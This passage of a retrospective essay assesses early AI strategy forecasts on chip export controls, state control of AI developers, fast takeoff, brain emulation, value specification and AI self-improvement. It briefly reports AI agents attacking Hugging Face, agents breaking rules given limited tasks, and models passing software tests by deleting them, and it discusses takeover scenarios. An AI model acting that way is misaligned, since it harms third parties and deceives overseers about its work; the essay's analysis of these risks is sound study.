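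Better algorithms also help the leader, so a country with ten times as many chips can stay ahead even though its rival eventually matches each of its capabilities. If algorithms become *r* times as efficient each year and the rival's computing power grows by a factor of *g*, a rival that starts with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power reaches the leader's present level after ln *k*/ln(*rg*) years. With *k* = 10 and both *r* and *g* equal to 3, that takes about 13 months. Export controls can therefore preserve a lead, but they can't permanently keep a dangerous capability from a determined state.

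Chip controls are more useful than they appear from the training figures alone, because running models also takes chips. Each additional user or agent needs computing power, and Amodei and Hernandez noted in 2018 that most neural network computing already went to running models rather than training them. Each installation of Kimi K3 needs 64 chips, so 10,000 chips could host about 150. A country short of chips might build an excellent model and still be unable to give its whole workforce access, or to run tens of thousands of AI researchers. The controls offer little protection against a criminal group that needs only one installation. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some narrow models could be dangerous even though they need very little computing power.

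Hwang anticipated some of these problems. He warned that the control offered by hardware "may not be permanent", and that fear of losing access to chips might push people to find methods that need fewer. DeepSeek's efficiency looks like an example, but the controls may not be the reason for it, since any company wants to save money on chips.

### Whether the controls have worked

A supporter of the controls would point out that the United States has enforced them only partially. Chinese companies could buy the H800 for the first year and the H20 for much of the next two, and could rent better chips abroad until November 2026. They still had fewer advanced chips than their American competitors. People smuggled and rented restricted chips, which suggests that they had no equally good alternative.

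One argument against the controls is that Chinese developers are still only months behind American ones and publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Four years of controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for months that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

Huang had a commercial interest in this argument, and recent events count against part of it. Hwang describes a 2014 Chinese plan to spend $100 billion to $150 billion to lead the chip industry by 2030, so Beijing wanted its own chips eight years before the controls. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing blocked most deliveries. Selling to China evidently didn't persuade its government to stay dependent on American chips, although it might have before 2022, because the government then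 had less reason to expect a cutoff.

The short lag is weaker evidence that chip controls have failed than it looks, because it doesn't depend only on chips. Chinese developers also learn from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that without that help the lag would be 13 or 14 months, close to the 13 months in the example above, where the rival has a tenth of the computing power. The match may be luck, since the example's growth rates are illustrative, but the example shows how a large shortage of chips could be compatible with a small gap in capability. Chip controls also lose much of their effect if the leader's models are easy to imitate.

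Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Chinese developers also had less money than American ones, which would have kept them somewhat behind anyway. The most defensible conclusion is that the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, and probably delayed them by months rather than years.

Whether a delay of that size makes AI safer depends on what the leader does with it. The controls may increase both the leader's advantage and the enmity between the rivals, which have opposite effects on safety in the 2013 race model. China's commerce ministry answered the November rule by promising countermeasures, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

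## The prediction that states would become central

Only a government can impose export controls, but several early writers expected governments to do far more than that, and some expected them to end up running the most advanced AI projects. The phrase "states will play a central role" covers all of these expectations, so almost any government announcement seems to confirm it. It is easier to check as three separate claims:

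- *Attention*: governments will treat advanced AI as a matter of national security.
- *Control*: governments will limit what private developers can build, sell or release.
- *Ownership*: governments will run or own the leading projects.

Of the three claims, the one about government attention is the safest and the one about ownership is the boldest, because a government can worry about AI without restricting anyone and can restrict a company heavily without owning it.

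### Who predicted what

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considered whether governments could slow down work on human-level AI to make it safer. Some people who expected such AI thought regulation was bound to fail because countries would compete, citing the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman discussed how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. He was asking whether control could work, not whether governments would attempt it. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) followed up this work, considering AI that could replace people in almost every field, including AI research.

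In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a rapid rise to superintelligence. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that the armed forces of powerful countries wouldn't let private AI research continue indefinitely unless they were "very naive", and that at some point the US military would confiscate the project from Google or Goldman Sachs. The essay also quotes Sam Altman's view that governments, once they took superhuman AI seriously, were "likely to out-resource any private company".

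In July 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* at Harvard's Belfer Center. They expected AI to transform national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft and computers had. This amounts to predicting that states would pay attention to AI, but they wrote the study for a research agency of the American intelligence services, which were evidently paying attention already.

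Dafoe was less definite in 2018 than his reputation suggests. He listed corporate profit, public opinion, researchers' values, national wealth and national security among the considerations that might do most to shape AI, and left open which would matter most. He also described how AI could strengthen states even if companies built all of it. Surveillance and lie detection could help a government find and disrupt its opponents, and autonomous weapons could let a dictator use force without his officers' consent. He didn't predict the overall effect, because AI might also help citizens organise.

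Two other writers made forecasts that are easier to check. In *AI Nationalism*, published in June 2018, the investor Ian Hogarth predicted that AI would force governments to support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. Leung finished her Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), seven months after the end of the early period. She predicted that the American government would use tools such as export controls to restrict AI companies and researchers. She also expected companies to split over whether to work with the military, and researchers to lose political influence.

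Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made the most specific version of this prediction much later, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He forecast that the United States would have some form of government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think this required formal nationalisation. AI companies might keep their names and work for the government much as defence contractors do.

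### How the state was supposed to take over

The argument that AI would come under state ownership has three steps. First, an AI system does something impressive enough for officials to notice. Military and intelligence agencies then conclude that such systems could decide a war or leave the country open to attack. Finally, the government takes control of the companies that build them, which it can do because it has the legal authority and more money than anyone else.

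Officials became interested in AI when it was much weaker than the systems Shulman and Armstrong were writing about. In May 2017 a program made by DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Leung reports that some analysts connect the two events. American officials then treated China's plans as a reason to hurry. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, called for a "Sputnik moment", and in 2018 the Pentagon created a centre to coordinate about 600 AI projects.

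The Go match can't explain all of this, because the Pentagon had made AI central to its military strategy in 2014, before DeepMind's program beat any champion. It had also funded AI research for decades. Advances in AI did lead to military interest, but this didn't require the dramatic breakthrough that early writers imagined.

The last step is much weaker. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* says private AI might escape nationalisation if it improved too suddenly for anyone to react, or if its developers hid or moved to a country where nobody could take it over. The leading companies have stayed private for none of these reasons. They work openly in the United States, advertise their progress and brief officials about it. The government has known about them for years and has not taken them over.

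### What private money and talent change

One reason is that Altman's remark about resources has not held up so far. Leung noted that Amazon and Alphabet spent a combined $30 billion on research and development in 2017, while the American government's 2019 budget included $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems. The comparison is rough, since much of the companies' research had nothing to do with AI, but the gap has since grown much wider. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77%, while Congress authorised about $900 billion for all American defence in fiscal 2026.

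Not all of the $725 billion is for AI, and a government could outspend the companies by raising taxes or borrowing as it would for a war. But it has little reason to do so while investors are paying. Private spending gives the country the data centres and models it wants without a vote in Congress, and officials can buy access to them. A government that seized the companies would also have to pay for the next generation of chips.

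The researchers are another obstacle, because a government that seizes a lab's computers can't easily make the staff keep having good ideas. In March 2018 reporters revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it wouldn't renew the contract.

Leung thought people were reading too much into this victory. Amazon continued selling facial recognition to government customers after its employees objected, and Microsoft kept its contract with the immigration authorities. Anduril, a defence start-up, began working on Project Maven. Leung argued that researchers have the most power when a technology is new and few people understand it, and that companies gain more control over them as they pay for more of the research.

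Her historical cases of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography also suggest that the American government kept more influence where the industry depended on it as a customer. This matters for the ownership claim because AI companies sell mainly to businesses and the public, so the government can't direct them simply by threatening to buy less.

### Attention: a safe prediction that came true

Governments now treat advanced AI as a security matter. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test powerful models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, a name that suggests the government was at least as interested in helping the industry as in guarding against it. Security specialists now study AGI too, which few of them discussed seriously in 2014. *The Artificial General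 Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers on whether the greatest danger comes from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race to build it, and on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance.

In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The choice of an intelligence chief is consistent with what Bostrom wrote.

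The talks with China are relevant to Shulman's question of whether competition between countries makes regulation futile. They show that two rivals can agree to discuss AI, and a channel for reporting incidents might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds, so both governments could use it faithfully and still race as fast as before.

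The prediction that governments would pay attention to AI deserves only modest credit, because most clear statements of it date from 2017 or later, when the Chinese plan and Project Maven were already under way. Some of the forecasters also helped bring about what they had predicted. Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce that grew into the AI Safety Institute, and Leung became the institute's chief technology officer. Governments might have acted more slowly if people like them hadn't joined, though this doesn't make their forecasts wrong.

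### Control: strong in some places, voluntary in others

Leung's prediction about export controls was a good one. She wrote it three years before the American chip rules, although the Commerce Department had already asked in November 2018 for comments on controlling AI exports. She also warned that such controls would be of limited use against software, because they had failed to stop cryptography from spreading. The United States has since relied mainly on controlling hardware. Its one serious attempt to restrict exports of model weights was in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it later abandoned.

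Governments vary widely in how much control they have over what companies do at home. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to register many public chatbots with the authorities, which gives the government influence before release. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission similar leverage after release. From August 2026, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

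These are legal powers over American companies, and a voluntary promise can't replace them. But they are four months old and may never be used against a leading developer, and the EU has shown some reluctance to press ahead. In July it postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

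The American government has jurisdiction over the most powerful companies, but it chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

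People had expected an event like the July attack on Hugging Face to bring strict regulation. But OpenAI itself decided to pause training that autumn, and it will decide when its safeguards are good enough to continue. The government's main public response was an agreement that the companies could legally have ignored.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The military made the clearest American attempt to coerce an AI developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

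Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Instead, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, a label usually associated with companies linked to foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

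Leung had predicted that companies would come under pressure to serve defence and would split over whether to do so. But she expected famous companies to refuse military work and obscure ones to accept it. By 2026 the famous companies were all willing to sell to the Pentagon, including Google, which had abandoned its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Even Anthropic objected to only two uses. She underestimated how far the industry would move towards the military.

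It is harder to say who won. The government showed that it could punish a company severely for refusing its terms, and other developers will have noticed. But it didn't get what it had asked for, because Anthropic kept its restrictions and went on training models for its other customers. The contract was worth at most $200 million when the company said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. This is what Leung's historical cases would suggest about an industry that doesn't depend on sales to the government. The threat to use the 1950 law was more serious, because a company can't avoid a legal command by finding other buyers, and a future government might carry out that threat.

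The evidence for her prediction that researchers would lose influence is mixed. No employee protest since 2018 has had as clear an effect on military work as the one at Google. But employees at several companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for the ability to slow AI down, and within two months their chief executives were publicly calling for something similar. The employees may have persuaded them, or both groups may have been reacting to the summer's accidents.

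### Ownership: no sign of it yet

No government owns or runs a leading AI developer. China's was a likely candidate to nationalise AI early, because it has more power over companies and fewer legal obstacles to seizing one. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are private businesses, and Beijing hasn't gathered the country's scarce chips into one national project.

None of this refutes Bostrom, who said governments would try to nationalise a project that they thought was close to superintelligence. Perhaps none of them thinks so yet. The essay that predicted the military would confiscate Google's project said only that this would happen "at some point", so the fact that it hasn't been refuted is not evidence for it. Aschenbrenner gave a deadline, but it is still one or two years away.

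Aschenbrenner's idea of a government project allows companies to keep their legal independence, so someone could declare his prediction a success by counting any large defence contract as the start of one. A stricter test is whether officials decide what the company trains, who works on it and who may use the result. The Pentagon's contracts fall far short of that test, as the dispute with Anthropic showed.

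### Slow takeover or private path

Believers in the strong version can make a coherent case that each step governments took went further than the last. Governments ignored advanced AI in 2014, took an interest in 2017, restricted chips in 2022 and began testing models in 2023. By 2026 the Pentagon was threatening to compel a developer, and the president had put an intelligence chief in charge of superintelligence. States often move slowly until an emergency, then very quickly, and AI hasn't yet caused a disaster large enough to count as one.

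The same record fits a largely private path at least as well. Private companies choose what to build, pay for it, decide when to pause and negotiate with governments as near-equals. Biden's order no longer requires American companies to report their largest training runs. Britain's institute tests models because developers let it. On this view, governments have settled into buying and promoting AI and occasionally bullying its developers, and they benefit too much from private investment to want to replace it.

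The private path seems to describe 2026 better, though that is weak evidence about what would happen in an emergency. Most of the events people cite would have been likely on either path. Someone who thinks the two paths equally probable might give a voluntary accord an 80% chance if governments were slowly taking over and a 70% chance if they weren't. Seeing the accord should then raise their estimate of a slow takeover only from 50% to 53%. A law that let officials stop a training run would be much stronger evidence. If it had a 40% chance of passing on the takeover path and a 5% chance on the private path, its passage would raise their estimate from 50% to 89%.

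Such a law would matter most the first time an agency used it against a company that objected, because a company that stops voluntarily doesn't show whether anyone could have made it stop. Government funding for the largest training runs would also be telling, because the companies would then depend on the government in the way Leung found important.

Security might give states a less obvious way to gain influence over AI developers. If developers need help from national security agencies to keep out the best spies, as RAND expected, those agencies could ask in return to vet staff, approve buildings and restrict foreign customers. A company might accept each condition for good reasons and end up with much less independence than it had planned, even if nobody ever proposed nationalising it.

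## Claims from the same years that failed or remain undecided

Some early predictions have not come true. For example, no government has nationalised a leading AI developer. The researchers who wrote about races and secrecy also made claims about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, what kind would come first and which part of making it safe would be hardest. These questions mattered to them at least as much as the six famous conclusions, but their answers have held up less well.

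### The small project that outruns the world

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, argued on their shared blog about whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. In that debate Yudkowsky used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", for what he expected to happen. He expected a team of programmers to have some deep insights, combine them with published research, work in private for a while and produce an AI that can reprogram itself.

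Hanson asked why a group should be able to pull ahead of the world by improving its own AI when this hadn't worked for other tools. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart realised that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any group was going to pull ahead this way, it should have been Engelbart's, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

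Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. One was how much information leaks, because rivals who can see each other's work copy it. He thought this was the main reason farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier upheavals, such as the origin of life.

Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that AI projects wrote their own code and hardly used each other's work. He compared them to species, which share genes only among their own members. This may have been a fair description of the small groups then trying to build general AI, but it did not hold for later projects. OpenAI built its language models on the transformer, which researchers at Google had published, and Chinese developers have learned a great deal from American models. Hanson was right about leaks, and the leading companies have stayed within months of each other.

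Yudkowsky's claim about speed is harder to judge. Hanson summarised it as an AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. Yudkowsky corrected him the same month, saying the AI might need years to reach the critical point and that a takeoff lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson pointed out that the world might notice such an AI after one year and destroy it in the next. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secure for that long.

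People still disagree about what Yudkowsky was predicting. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, one person recalls reading him and MIRI as expecting a seed AI to improve itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed, and says that deferring to this view would have led to bad predictions. Another cites a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky declined to commit to a speed and stressed being ready for the fastest plausible case. On that reading, he wasn't making a forecast. It is clearer that he was wrong about the basement setting, even if he turns out to be right about the speed, because the leading developers have large staffs, spend billions of dollars on chips and advertise their progress.

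### Brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), FHI's roadmap for copying a human brain into software, argued that emulation had a well-defined goal that engineers could apparently reach by extending existing technology. For AI, it said, there was no "clear metric of how far we are from success". This comparison made emulation look like the more predictable route, but didn't quite amount to a forecast that emulation would come first. Hanson and some others leaned toward that forecast.

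AI was the less predictable technology, but it advanced much faster than brain emulation. Within fifteen years AI systems could hold a conversation on almost any subject, while nobody was close to emulating a human brain, so being able to list the steps to a goal is evidently a poor guide to how soon anyone will take them.

Emulation itself remains undecided. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists its requirements as a way to scan the brain, a way to turn the scan into a model, a computer to run the model, and a simulated body and environment. The paper is about whether all this is plausible by 2063, which is still decades away. Sandberg reports that a follow-up workshop in 2023 found that many of the hopes of 2007 had been realized in practice, although the field is still small. He helped write the roadmap, so he is likely to judge its progress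 favorably.

In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom supposed that engineers could reproduce a mind without understanding it, as long as they copied its low-level parts and the rules by which those parts change. Similarly, deep learning developers don't need a theory of how a model's skills work. The roadmap was therefore right that intelligence could come before an explanation of it, but this happened through deep learning rather than emulation.

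### Giving a machine human values

Early safety researchers often explained the danger of AI with stories about wishes. In one by Yudkowsky, you wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out of it. Nate Soares of MIRI used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. In a 2017 talk, he called that story "pretty realistic" by the standards of fiction about AI.

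Language models rarely make this kind of mistake. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He accepts that the researchers always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that nobody has shown how to make an AI care about them. His argument concerns a step in between, writing down a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, in a form that people can inspect and build into a machine. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". By 2023 anyone could describe a situation to GPT-4, ask whether it was good or bad, and usually get a sensible answer.

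Yudkowsky rejected this reading in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. In his view, the hard part is shaping the machine's preferences. The complexity of human values adds to the difficulty, because developers must get a great deal of detail into those preferences and can't expect to do so by luck.

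As another commenter summarised the disagreement, Barnett's side could say that the detail no longer matters much, because a short instruction to ask a language model what is good now replaces all of it. A sceptic replied that you could just as easily tell the machine to phone a random person, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Others objected that a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the AI's own reasoning. That is an advantage, but the machine still needs goals that lead it to follow the advice.

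Yudkowsky's reply is weaker on timing. One critic in the same discussion said Yudkowsky had expected AI to grasp human concepts only after it became superintelligent, or very shortly before. Some evidence supports this. In 2010 somebody remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered "Well said". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. The mistake matters in practice because researchers have had years to experiment on machines that understand instructions but can't take over the world.

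The events of 2026 favour Yudkowsky's side on whether AI systems care. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, though they could presumably have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. Still, training seems to change what models pursue. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* notes that current models "pass" a software test by deleting it less often than earlier ones did. Nobody knows whether such improvements will last in systems much more capable than their trainers.

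The early claim combined two problems. Stating what people value, at least well enough for everyday decisions, proved much easier than the stories about genies and enchanted brooms suggested, but making a powerful system act on those values reliably may be as hard as Yudkowsky thought.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

Just after the early period ended, FHI published an alternative to the idea of a single self-improving machine. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. AI would also speed up AI research, but through many tools spread across the industry, so no single machine would have to rewrite itself. People could have superhuman help without building an agent with its own goals.

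Drexler's prediction that AI would develop as separate services has a mixed record. Companies sell AI as a service, and AI-assisted research mostly consists of many separate tasks that people assign and review. But the same general model now translates text, designs circuits and writes code, so the separate services have largely merged into one product. Since about 2024, developers have also worked hard to make that product an agent. Giving an AI a limited task hasn't always kept it within limits either, as an incident involving Hugging Face showed.

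### Self-improvement, a verdict that changed

A reader who scored these claims in 2023 might well have marked the one about rapid self-improvement as a failure. AI was improving mainly because developers spent more on training, and a program can't get a thousand times as many chips by rewriting its own code. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

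Grace (2018) complained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that years of debate on the question had changed hardly anyone's mind. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated it again in 2021 in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. Christiano defended a "soft takeoff", in which investment and capability climb continuously and the world looks very strange before AGI arrives.

Even Christiano's slow takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano recently put the chance of this slow version at 40%. This is second-hand, but it suggests that the best-known defender of gradual progress now thinks a faster takeoff is more likely.

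MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how smooth trends could produce such a change. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. If AI now contributed 1% as much research effort as people do and its contribution grew tenfold each year, total effort would rise by 14% in the first year, by 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. Anyone watching only the total would see a sudden acceleration, even though AI's contribution grew at a constant rate.

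More effort doesn't guarantee proportionally more progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Hanson had made this point in 2008, when he wrote that a self-improvement loop must be "much stronger than contrary muting effects". A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Let the first doubling of an AI's capability take 12 months, and let each later doubling take *f* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is:

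12 × (1 − *f*^*n*)/(1 − *f*) months

If AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty and *f* is 0.8, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and progress keeps speeding up. If *f* is 1.1, they take about 16 years, and progress keeps slowing down. A modest difference in *f* therefore determines whether there is an explosion or a slowdown, and *f* is hard to measure from outside a company.

The evidence from 2026 shows that AI is doing much more of the research, but not whether the number is above or below 1. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast if Claude did its share instantly and everyone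 else worked at their old speed.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests a larger effect, but extra chips and staff may explain some of the speedup. Chen and colleagues' agents did alignment research without help, but they needed benchmarks to guide them. We would know that the loop sustains itself only if progress kept accelerating while a company's chips and staff stayed the same. Companies are unlikely to run that experiment while they are buying chips as fast as they can.

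Rapid self-improvement is therefore a real possibility again, but unlike in Yudkowsky's account, it would begin inside very large companies that have close rivals and that governments already watch.

| Claim | Date | Verdict in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers could write a seed AI by 2010 | 2000 | Failed | The deadline passed, and trained networks worked instead |
| Emulation is a more predictable goal than AI | 2008 | Failed as a guide to what comes first | Language models arrived while emulation remained distant |
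| A small private team will outrun the world | 2008–2011 | Failed so far | Progress needs huge budgets, and rivals copy each other |
| AI will improve itself very rapidly | 2008 | Undecided | AI does more of the research, but the loop may not sustain itself |
| Understanding English comes just before controlling the world | 2010 | Failed | Language models have understood English for years |
| Stating human values for a machine is hard | 2016–2017 | Mostly failed | Models judge everyday cases about as people do |
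| Making an AI act on those values is hard | Throughout | Undecided | Training helps, but agents still break rules |
| Advanced AI will be a set of separate services | 2019 | Mixed | Companies sell services, but one general model provides them |

### What separates the survivors

Claims about incentives may last longer than claims about how AI is built, because companies and governments want much the same things whatever the technology. Hanson, for example, favoured brain emulation, and one of his posts in the debate is called "I Heart Cyc", after a project that tried to build AI by entering facts by hand. Neither approach led to today's AI, but he predicted the shape of the industry with his economic argument about leaks. Yudkowsky's clearest mistakes were also technical. He wrote in 2008 that intelligence was mostly architecture and architecture was mostly deep insights, which left out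 most of what developers have since spent their money on.

The rule has exceptions. The prediction that armed forces would confiscate the leading AI project was about what governments want, and it has done badly so far. The race model's warning about public information also concerned incentives, and later work narrowed it to races in which a small lead is decisive. Some technical claims have held up very well. Moravec and Bostrom were right in 1998 that weak hardware was holding AI back, and the whole case for information security depends on the technical fact that software is easy to copy.

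The claims that held up seem to be ones that would be true of many kinds of AI. Thieves can copy a hand-written program, an emulated brain or a trained network, and rivals will hurry to build any of the three if the reward is large enough. The claim about the basement project and the prediction of confiscation had more ways to be wrong because each depended on an extra condition. The first required a kind of AI in which a few insights matter more than money, and the second required that private investors wouldn't pay for the next generation of chips.

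The lasting claims had few conditions, which also makes them less impressive, because such claims are easier to get right and give less guidance. Someone in 2008 who wanted to prepare for advanced AI, and who knew which claims would last, would have worried about races and theft but wouldn't have known whether to hire neuroscientists, logicians or chip experts.

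## Whether the claims were original or borrowed

Claims that are true of many kinds of AI are often true outside AI too. Oil companies bidding for drilling rights, firms chasing the same patent and physicists afraid of a German bomb faced most of these problems long before FHI existed. So a claim can be correct and durable even though the people who made it added little, either because they borrowed it or because someone else would soon have made it.

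### Where the ideas came from

The unilateralist's curse has the clearest precedent. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at an oil company, used the winner's curse, the tendency of the most over-optimistic bidder to win, to explain why firms were earning poor returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their curse has "the same basic structure". They say it differs in that a bidder wants the tract to be valuable to her, while a unilateralist wants to serve the common good.

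Even that difference had a precedent in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 paper on juries that must be unanimous to convict. All the jurors want the right verdict and any one of them can block a conviction, so this is the veto version of the curse. A juror who considers only the case in which her vote is decisive may vote to convict against her own judgement, so a jury that must be unanimous can convict innocent people more often than one that decides by majority.

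Bostrom and colleagues don't cite that paper or the one on oil. For the winner's curse they rely partly on a 1988 survey by the economist Richard Thaler, and they describe their own result as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Nearly all the mathematics was in print fifteen years before their working paper. They added a warning about what happens when people act without holding a vote, and a principle for dealing with it.

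The claims about AI races had precedents in two fields. Economists began modelling patent races in the late 1970s. In these models, several firms pay for research and the first to succeed takes the patent. Each firm ignores the losses it causes the others, so together they often spend too much. In international relations, the security dilemma, a term from 1950, describes how one state arms itself to feel safe, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both end up worse off. FHI's 2013 model changed the patent race by letting a careless winner harm everyone, including itself, so each team has to decide how much safety to give up.

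Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had already made most of the race argument informally in 1993, twenty years before FHI's model. He wrote that automation offers such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure somebody else got it first. He also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. FHI's model added an analysis of how the danger changes with the number of teams, their hostility and what they know about each other.

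The warning about racing against an imaginary rival had a precedent in the Cold War as well as in the German bomb. In the late 1950s, American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty.

Differential technological development comes mostly from the debate over nanotechnology. Eric Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that nobody could reliably suppress self-copying machines, and that responsible countries should stay ahead long enough to build "active shields" against them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought such shields would be dangerous themselves, and in 2000 he called for people to give up the riskiest research. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom agreed with Drexler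 that bans would not be reliable, and he extended Drexler's plan for nanotechnology to all technologies. Drexler joined Bostrom's institute, FHI, in 2011, according to Sandberg.

Chip controls have a much longer history than AI strategy. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran a committee, CoCom, that kept advanced technology, including computers, from the Soviet bloc. Milder controls survived in policy towards China. In 2021 The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters story, described limiting China's chip industry to two generations behind America's as "a longstanding regulatory practice". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains that before 2018 American policy still let firms throughout the chip supply chain sell a range of products there. The House Foreign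 Affairs Committee (2024), reviewing the newer controls, described export controls as "reemerging" and compared the attitude behind them to earlier policy towards the Soviet Union.

The claims about secrecy had a clear precedent in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad not to publish their work on chain reactions, but a group in Paris published its results anyway, an example of what was named the unilateralist's curse seventy years later. The Manhattan Project then kept its secrets out of the newspapers, but Soviet spies obtained some of them and helped their country test a bomb by 1949. Anyone who knew this history could have guessed that states would try to steal a powerful technology.

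The Manhattan Project was also the model for the idea that states would take over AI development. The US government had already funded AI for decades when FHI was founded. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on goals such as a driverless military vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. Its supporters pointed to a rival Japanese computing project, so the programme was already part of a race between countries.

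### Four tests of a contribution

Nearly every idea has ancestors, so finding them doesn't settle how much the early researchers contributed. Four tests help to tell a contribution from a restatement:

- *Independence*: did other people reach the same conclusion without the early work?
- *Lead*: how many years earlier did the early work reach it?
- *Path*: does a documented route run from the work to a decision, through citations, staff or the decision-makers' own accounts?
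- *Addition*: did the work supply something the older idea lacked?

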